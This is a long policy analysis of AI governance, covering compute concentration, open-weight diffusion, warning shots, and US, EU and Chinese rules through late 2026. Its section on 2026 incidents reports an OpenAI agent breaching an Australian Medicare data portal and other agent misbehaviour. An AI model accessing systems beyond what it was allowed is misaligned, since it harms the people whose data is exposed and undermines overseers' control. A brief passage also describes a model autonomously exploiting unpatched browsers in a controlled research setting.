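The same fear made violent proposals respectable. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. People who hope that an AI disaster will make radical policies possible should expect some of those policies to be dangerous.

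### Why fear may not slow a race

A demonstration of a weapon's power can make agreement more valuable and cheating more tempting. In one of the earlier examples based on Coe and Vaynman's model, the benefit of an agreement was 1, the gain from arming was 3, and an agreement needed a 36% chance of detecting cheating. If a shock raises the benefit to 1.5, the required chance falls to 16%. But if the shock also convinces governments that the weapon is more valuable than they thought, and the gain from arming rises to 5, the required chance rises to 49%. The bombing of Hiroshima seems to have had both effects, since it led to proposals for international control and sped up the Soviet nuclear programme.

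In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses a different model to argue that a limited disaster would not slow a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task people can). The argument depends on the assumption that a catastrophe would harm both competitors, whoever caused it.

Suppose that deploying the technology first is worth 10 and carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that does 100 in harm to each side. (These numbers are invented, and the example is much simpler than Tan's model.) The first to deploy can expect 10 − 20, or −10. A competitor that waits while the other deploys faces the same risk without the gain, so it can expect −20. If the harm to each side is 1,000 instead, the figures become −190 and −200. Going first is still better by 10, because the greater harm lowers both figures equally.

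The example also shows the limits of the argument. If both sides hold back, each gets 0, which is better than any of those results, and the advantage of mutual restraint grows with the danger. Fear therefore gives both sides a stronger reason to seek a verifiable agreement, though no reason to stop alone. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the winner takes nearly everything. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose model Tan discusses, find that mutual restraint can be stable when the sides choose before the race starts and the risk outweighs the advantage of going first. A warning shot could also make winning look less valuable by showing that the winner might not be able to control what it had built.

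Tan suggests changing the incentives directly, by making developers liable for the harm they cause or requiring the winner to share its gains. Neither happens automatically after a disaster. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that the policies adopted when a window for reform opens are often those that are ready and look easy. It adds that some shocks may seem to call for more AI, especially if governments focus on making society more resilient instead of preventing the danger.

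The launch of Sputnik illustrates this ambiguity. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Soviet satellite as a shock that changed institutions. It did change them, but the United States responded by competing harder. Governments might do the same if a rival's AI system caused the shock.

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI also doubt that a disaster would by itself bring about those limits. Elmore, in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, argues that a warning shot works only on people who already know what evidence would convince them that AI is dangerous, recognise that evidence quickly, and see what to do next. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly expects a useful response only if people were already worried.

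### Preparing before politics allows it

Experts disagree about what held nuclear verification back. Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* says rivals could not agree on nuclear limits until engineers had built the technology to check them. Panda and his co-author James McKeon accept that technology was a constraint, but they think domestic and international politics was the main obstacle and expect the same for AI.

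The monitoring system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban supports Panda and McKeon's view. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force, but the Stimson Center notes that the system's sensors have detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Scientists can therefore build a working verification system before governments are ready to bind themselves, but having one does not make governments willing to do so.

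Panda and McKeon also say that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA inspects a country's civilian programme, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check that each is keeping its promises to the other. An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA might work well for checking how companies use their chips but poorly for verifying an agreement between Washington and Beijing on military systems. Having the wrong kind of inspectorate ready after a shock would repeat the problem of 2001.

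Some preparation has begun. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec assesses whether each of 24 of the agency's tools could apply to AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes domestic rules based on those for American nuclear plants, biological laboratories and aircraft. A developer would make a detailed case that its system does not threaten national security, then report any event that weakened a claim in that case. This would catch some warning signs before anyone was hurt.

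### The AI incidents of 2026

Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June one OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules on AI.

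The Medicare breach has some of the features that led to rules after Chernobyl. Investigators know which company's system was responsible, the harm crossed a border, and the affected government learned of it late. A duty to notify other countries promptly would be an obvious remedy and a fairly light burden, but it would not limit what companies build.

Even a notification rule must define what to report. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), major incident databases include events that nearly caused harm, while recent laws tend to cover narrower categories of actual harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a related gap in countries that rely on reporting rules from other fields. If an AI incident involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious payment, nobody may have to report it, however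 serious it is. South Korea's guidance for financial firms avoids this problem by requiring a report when there is concern that an incident may occur.

OpenAI also changed its own practices after outside researchers reported gaps in its monitoring of internal agents in October. It said it now monitors all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Company measures can matter a great deal if a whole industry adopts them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, points out that every American nuclear utility joined a new safety institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He adds that regulators, insurers or courts also need to make such systems hard to ignore, and that AI has nothing comparable yet.

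The deadliest of these events has the least certain connection to AI. During the war on Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports, sourced to US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The military was using Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Without an agreed cause, it is hard to say whether the right response is limits on AI, better intelligence or stricter human checks.

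A series of smaller incidents may do more to change policy than any one of them, since opportunities for reform tend to come after repeated experience. Concern can also grow without a disaster. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans said AI needs regulation, and remarks that the public turned against the technology before feeling most of its effects. In June the federal government responded only by asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

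## Measurements of how concentrated or diffuse AI is

Whether a 30-day review is long or short depends on how quickly other developers can match a new model. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support both the optimists' claim that few companies and countries have the hardware to build the most capable models and the pessimists' claim that capabilities spread quickly, whoever owns the hardware.

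Many of the figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates, satellite images and test results. It publishes its methods and often a range of uncertainty. But an error in an assumption that its estimates share, such as how different chips compare, would affect several of them.

### Who makes and owns the chips

TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing, and only ASML supplies the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chip design is a little less concentrated. Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia's chips, and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's.

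Epoch AI adds up chips of different speeds by converting them to "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. This is a rough guide to real performance, which varies with the task.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides chipmakers' sales among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It counts a chip when its maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

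OpenAI and Anthropic rent rather than own nearly all the chips they use, so a government could reach both developers through a few cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much chip capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
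| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how these companies divide their chips between AI research and other work.

All five developers are American, and most of the hardware is in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

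Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. The data ended before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its newest chips, called Rubin.

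Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so about 60% of the capacity was less than a year old. If growth continued at that rate, regulators who registered only new chips would cover most of the world's AI compute within a year.

### The price of staying at the frontier

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The leading systems' performance doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, Colossus, had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion and drew as much power as 250,000 households.

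Growth at the top has since been faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers' spending has risen too. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Part of that money pays for serving customers, so the total overstates the cost of building a model. But a company that wants to compete at the frontier now needs billions of dollars and a site large enough to be visible in satellite images.

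### One of China's largest sites

Researchers used such images to measure Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye used the number and size of the cooling units on a building's roof to estimate how much power the equipment inside could use, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. They used signs such as blurred fans and water vapour to judge whether the others were running. They then worked out which Huawei chips were on sale when each building opened, assuming four months between sale and use.

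Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity, a large gap even at the top of the interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still only an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

A single site is weak evidence about a whole country, but Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power in total than Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. They attribute much of this gap to American export controls, which have left Huawei dependent on older manufacturing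 processes and short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor.

Huawei's chips are nevertheless good enough for some important work. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies that each chip is worth about half an H100, so the order would provide nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly matching Horinger's capacity. DeepSeek planned to use the chips to run models and had no plans to train on them. In December, TechNode reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models, according to DeepSeek.

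This division of labour fits both verdicts. China still struggles to replace American chips for training, but a country that can run good models on its own hardware is less exposed to a cut-off.

### Smuggled chips and scattered sites

Smuggling could make official estimates of Chinese compute too low. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its estimates of how many chips Chinese companies own, and those companies can also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, under which sellers check who their buyers are, to learn how others get around its controls.

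Even if smugglers had doubled the amount of compute that reached China since 2022, from 10% of the world's total to 20%, the United States would still have received more than three times as much as China. Smuggling on that scale would be a serious failure of enforcement and would provide more than enough compute for several large training projects.

Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's own suppliers provided in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then, the weakness of each chip would limit Huawei almost as much as the shortage of memory.

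Developers could also avoid attention by spreading a training run across many sites. Their chips are already in several places. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than Colossus 2 holds a year later, so no single site could have contained them. But about half of that compute served customers, and much of the rest went to experiments. Training one model across distant sites is a separate engineering problem, because the chips must exchange results often and links between sites are slower than links within them.

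Splitting a training run among a few large sites would not hide it very well. Matching Colossus 2 would take 14 sites the size of Horinger, and researchers could measure each of them from its roof. With sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents, matching it would take more than 200. But a cheat might need far less computing power, and 23 of these smaller sites could hold a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Outsiders would probably miss many sites of that size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, leaving more than half still unmapped. Satellites alone are not enough, but inspectors with legal powers and access to sales records should do better.

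### Falling prices

While the frontier has become more expensive, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of using any given level of capability has fallen 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

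The downward trend in price is clearer than its speed. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates an average fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023, which compounds to 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five- to tenfold a year. An older Epoch AI analysis found annual falls ranging from ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score. Benchmarks may exaggerate progress if developers train models to do well on them, and these five do not test skills such as hacking or work with dangerous viruses.

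Companies can still control AI when its price is low. The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that leading companies' models are getting cheaper at every level of performance, which makes open-weight competitors less of a threat than they appear. The companies can still cut off a customer, but that stops mattering once somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability.

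### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding out when the best closed models first performed as well as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have used this method, and so does *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
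|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking and related cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and related cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

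The lag is longer on private benchmarks, probably because developers cannot tune their models to questions they have never seen. A lag of three or four months may therefore understate how far behind these models are in practice. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Open-weight models have been catching up on AISI's tests of cyber skills, where earlier ones were 6 to 10 months behind, but Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag has grown by a month.

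A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leading this group on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to the news site The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report in November 2026 that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as American businesses using such models. The chairs said that companies liked the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, and warned that removing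 them later would take years. These examples show that large American companies have a commercial interest in keeping the models available, though they don't establish how common the practice is.

### How both sets of figures can be true

Measurements of concentration track the most advanced AI at any given time, while measurements of diffusion track a fixed level of capability, such as a score of 75% on a particular science test. The two can therefore give very different results.

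Suppose that a developer spends $100 million to reach some capability for the first time, and that the cost of reaching it then falls 13-fold a year. After t years it costs

$100 million / 13ᵗ

Suppose also that the price of a frontier project doubles every year, as the hardware cost of leading supercomputers did between 2019 and 2025. The table includes two slower rates of decline for comparison.

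| Years later | Same capability, falling 13-fold a year | Falling 5-fold | Falling 3-fold | New frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $7.7 million | $20 million | $33 million | $200 million |
| 2 | $590,000 | $4 million | $11 million | $400 million |
| 3 | $46,000 | $800,000 | $3.7 million | $800 million |

At the fastest rate, the cost drops below $1 million, which a small company could pay, in about 22 months. At the slowest rate, this takes a little over four years. In every case, only the richest developers can still reach the frontier.

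The 13-fold column is only illustrative, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running a model and the example is about the cost of creating one. These costs can move in opposite directions. A developer may spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run, or use an expensive model to teach a cheaper one. Competition can also lower the price of a service without making the model behind it easier to build. The real cost of training a model to a fixed level has surely fallen, since chips and algorithms have improved, but the trend in the price of answers is not a reliable measure of how fast.

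Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who only want to use a capability do not have to pay for training. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of a year or less before. In the example, users would then pay a few thousand dollars for hardware, even if training the capability again still cost millions.

### What governments can control

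The facts that support the optimistic verdict are true of frontier AI. A handful of American companies use most of the compute that goes into the leading models, a few suppliers make the chips, and the largest data centers are hard to hide. The United States could regulate most of this activity by itself. An international agreement on the largest training runs would have to include China, but it could begin with few members.

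The gap in capability is smaller than the gap in hardware. Suppose a rival has 14 times less compute, like Horinger compared with Colossus 2, and can match today's frontier only when the compute needed has fallen 14-fold. The rival would lag by about a year if the requirement falls 13-fold a year, 20 months if it falls fivefold a year, and 29 months if it falls threefold. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have a measured lag of only 3 to 10 months. The comparison is crude, since a developer can use several sites or rent chips abroad, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up for some of their disadvantage in other ways, probably including published research and distillation from stronger models. Chip controls may still have lengthened the lag, since nobody knows how short it would have been without them.

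Older capabilities are much harder to control than those at the frontier. A regulator who uses a compute threshold to watch only the frontier has to keep raising it, so that it covers only a few very large projects. To keep one dangerous capability out of circulation, the regulator would have to lower the threshold every year. In the example, a rule that began with projects costing $100 million would have to cover projects costing as little as $46,000 three years later. The rule would then apply to thousands of businesses and university laboratories, and it would still miss everyone who had downloaded a finished model.

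Epoch AI's experiments with GLM 5.3, another open-weight model from Z.ai, illustrate what a downloaded model can do. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model studied such fixes for Firefox and worked out how to attack the versions people were still using. It broke into six versions for about $1,000 each, without human help. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, and they worked offline in a controlled setting.

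The spread of such abilities had not yet led to a measurable rise in harm to the public. Epoch AI reported that its polls with Ipsos in June and September 2026 showed no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short period, and a poll of the public would not pick up an attack on a few important targets.

Governments can control older capabilities at only one point, when a developer decides whether to publish its weights. Any limit on publication would have to apply before release and bind Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as American companies.

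## The record of AI policy from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have mostly signed declarations, required the largest developers to report on their safety work, and restricted chip sales, all of which are easier than limiting what developers publish. They have also repealed, postponed or stopped enforcing several of these rules, which pessimists take as confirmation that nobody can govern AI.

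But governments abandon rules for different reasons. American officials gave up most limits on encryption exports partly because the limits had stopped working. President Trump revoked a reporting rule for AI developers on his first day back in office, before anyone knew whether it worked. The revocation is therefore weaker evidence than the encryption case about what governments can do, since it mostly reflects what one government wanted.

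### What each verdict predicts

The optimistic verdict implies fairly definite predictions about 2023 to 2026. The pessimistic verdict implies two sets of predictions, because some pessimists think governments can't control AI and others think they could but won't.

| | Optimists expect | Those who think governments can't expect | Those who think governments won't expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Binding rules on chips and the largest developers, which other countries copy | Rules, perhaps strict ones, about things that officials cannot monitor | Voluntary promises, and laws that lobbying has weakened |
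| Durability | Rules last, because few companies bear the cost | Governments give up after the rules fail | Governments drop rules before finding out whether they work |
| Compliance | Good, because regulators have few companies to watch | Widespread evasion | Good, because the rules demand little |
| Effect | Restricted countries fall behind, and developers take more care | Little change in who has dangerous capabilities | Little change, though stricter rules might have worked |

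Good compliance does little to show which of the three groups is right, since two of them expect it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow treaties applies to domestic law too. A company that already planned to publish a safety policy will obey a law that requires one.

The last row matters most and has the least evidence. Adopting a rule does not show that it works, and several of the rules from this period have been in force for a year or less. Three years is also a short time in which to judge a regime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and a verdict in 1971 would have come before India's first nuclear test and the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

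### Promises at summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China. They promised to keep talking and to share research, but accepted no limits.

Companies committed to more at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, among them China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Most of the large American developers had published a framework by the following spring, but each company chose its own limits and can revise them.

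After that the summits moved away from catastrophic risk. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry. A year later the United States signed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi that dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits.

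Optimists can fairly say that rival powers signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the danger, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and that they took much longer to agree on anything about the atomic bomb. But the declaration required almost nothing of them, so every group in the table would have predicted that they would sign it.

### American law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was a more serious attempt to monitor frontier training. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring these reports every quarter, but it never completed the regulation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

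No court had struck the order down, and no developer had openly defied it. Probably few finished models, if any, had crossed the threshold by then, so the order had hardly been tested. The review of powerful models that the Trump administration requested in June 2026 is voluntary.

California's legislature tried to go further than Biden in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September after heavy lobbying from both sides. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

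That is a version of the pessimists' objection to compute thresholds, but Newsom signed a law with the same threshold exactly a year later. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation.

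New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

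In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress was less hostile to these laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a ban on enforcing them from a budget bill.

Regulation of frontier developers passed after an earlier veto and spread to a second state, as optimists would expect. But both governors accepted disclosure requirements while rejecting requirements to withhold dangerous models. Most of the affected companies already published safety frameworks, so their compliance with SB 53 is weak evidence that the law changes what they do. A penalty against a developer for breaking its own published framework would be much stronger evidence.

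### Europe's moving deadlines

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious of these laws. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act has fallen behind its timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay to late harmonised standards. These technical specifications turn the Act's general duties into detailed requirements, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August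 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026.

In mid-2026 the EU passed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because of this delay. The amendments postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. They also added new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes to the Act are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time. If she is right, the same problems will return in 2027.

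This was partly a failure of administrative ability. Europe could not agree in time on what complying with the high-risk rules would involve across fields as different as policing, lending and medicine. Nobody had evaded the rules, because they had not yet taken effect.

The chapter on general-purpose models fared better. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later, on schedule. This is consistent with the view that a few developers are easier to govern than thousands of uses. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these models. It relies on a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, although the Act still applies to Meta.

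### Four years of chip controls

Export controls on chips are the best test of the optimistic verdict because they have lasted longer than any of the other measures and stop companies from selling a very profitable product. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, traces them to a rule the bureau issued on 7 October 2022.

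Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just below the limits. The bureau lowered the limits a year later to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. It calculated slowly but had fast memory, which made it useful for running trained models.

American policy on the H20 then changed three times in five months. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales to China, in July it agreed to resume them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Beijing nevertheless discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

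That December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200. It is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the government's own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a licence, and they would now consider each application on its merits. The rule came with conditions:

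- Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
- Buyers had to screen customers who used the chips remotely.

The US government approved sales of Nvidia's AI chips to ten Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive did not say why, but the Chinese government, which wants to depend less on American technology, had been withholding approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. By Epoch AI's method of comparing chips, their combined capacity is more than seven times the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

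Optimists and pessimists can both cite that stockpile as evidence. It shows that chips are easy to govern in a basic sense, since either government could stop hundreds of thousands of them from reaching their users, which nobody could do with a model's weights. But a Chinese government that turns away chips its own companies want is working toward a future without American suppliers, and if it succeeds, American controls will have less to restrict.

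### Rules that Washington never tried

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models. It would have sorted the world's countries into tiers and required licences for most large shipments of advanced chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

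The rule failed to win support and was never enforced, though pessimists sometimes list it among the failures of AI governance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to later changes, attributes the decision to protests from industry and American allies and partners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the rule by press release and formally removed it only 18 months later. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the press release legally counted as a rule. By May 2026 exporters were unsure whether an older requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed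 that it did.

A rule on affiliates had a similar fate. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses those companies owned. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Because the United States gave up the rule in return for trade concessions, the suspension is not evidence of whether it could have enforced the rule.

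### Closing the rental gap

Export controls on chips had a more serious weakness. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could rent them in data centres abroad, and this was largely legal for four years.

On 16 November 2026 the bureau announced a rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or less than 1% of Horinger's estimated capacity. Data centres that work together as one system count as one site, which should make it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up the work. The rule also covers chips whose owner starts serving Chinese customers after buying them.

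Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the commerce secretary considered these countries unusually likely to let chips pass to others. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

The same rule finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. The United States therefore tightened its controls on computing, which it had loosened for the H200 in January, while giving up a control on trained models that it had never enforced. Putting computing ahead of trained models is roughly what Sastry and colleagues' ratings would suggest.

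The government was divided over these decisions. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes disagreement within the administration over how to regulate chip sales abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) specifically states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

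### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged Trump to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Trump as resisting curbs on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, found that officials from the two countries were discussing safeguards while Trump rejected them in public.

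The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. According to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, China's account adds that the two countries can jointly prevent misuse.

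Neither text sets any limits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It is hard to say whether the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal would have qualified if the channel had existed then.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule was announced. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. They also discussed tariff cuts worth roughly $60 billion and agreed to keep their trade truce. Trump gave no details of the agreed guardrails.

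Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This was the most specific commitment from the talks, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in none of the written statements released afterward. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts.

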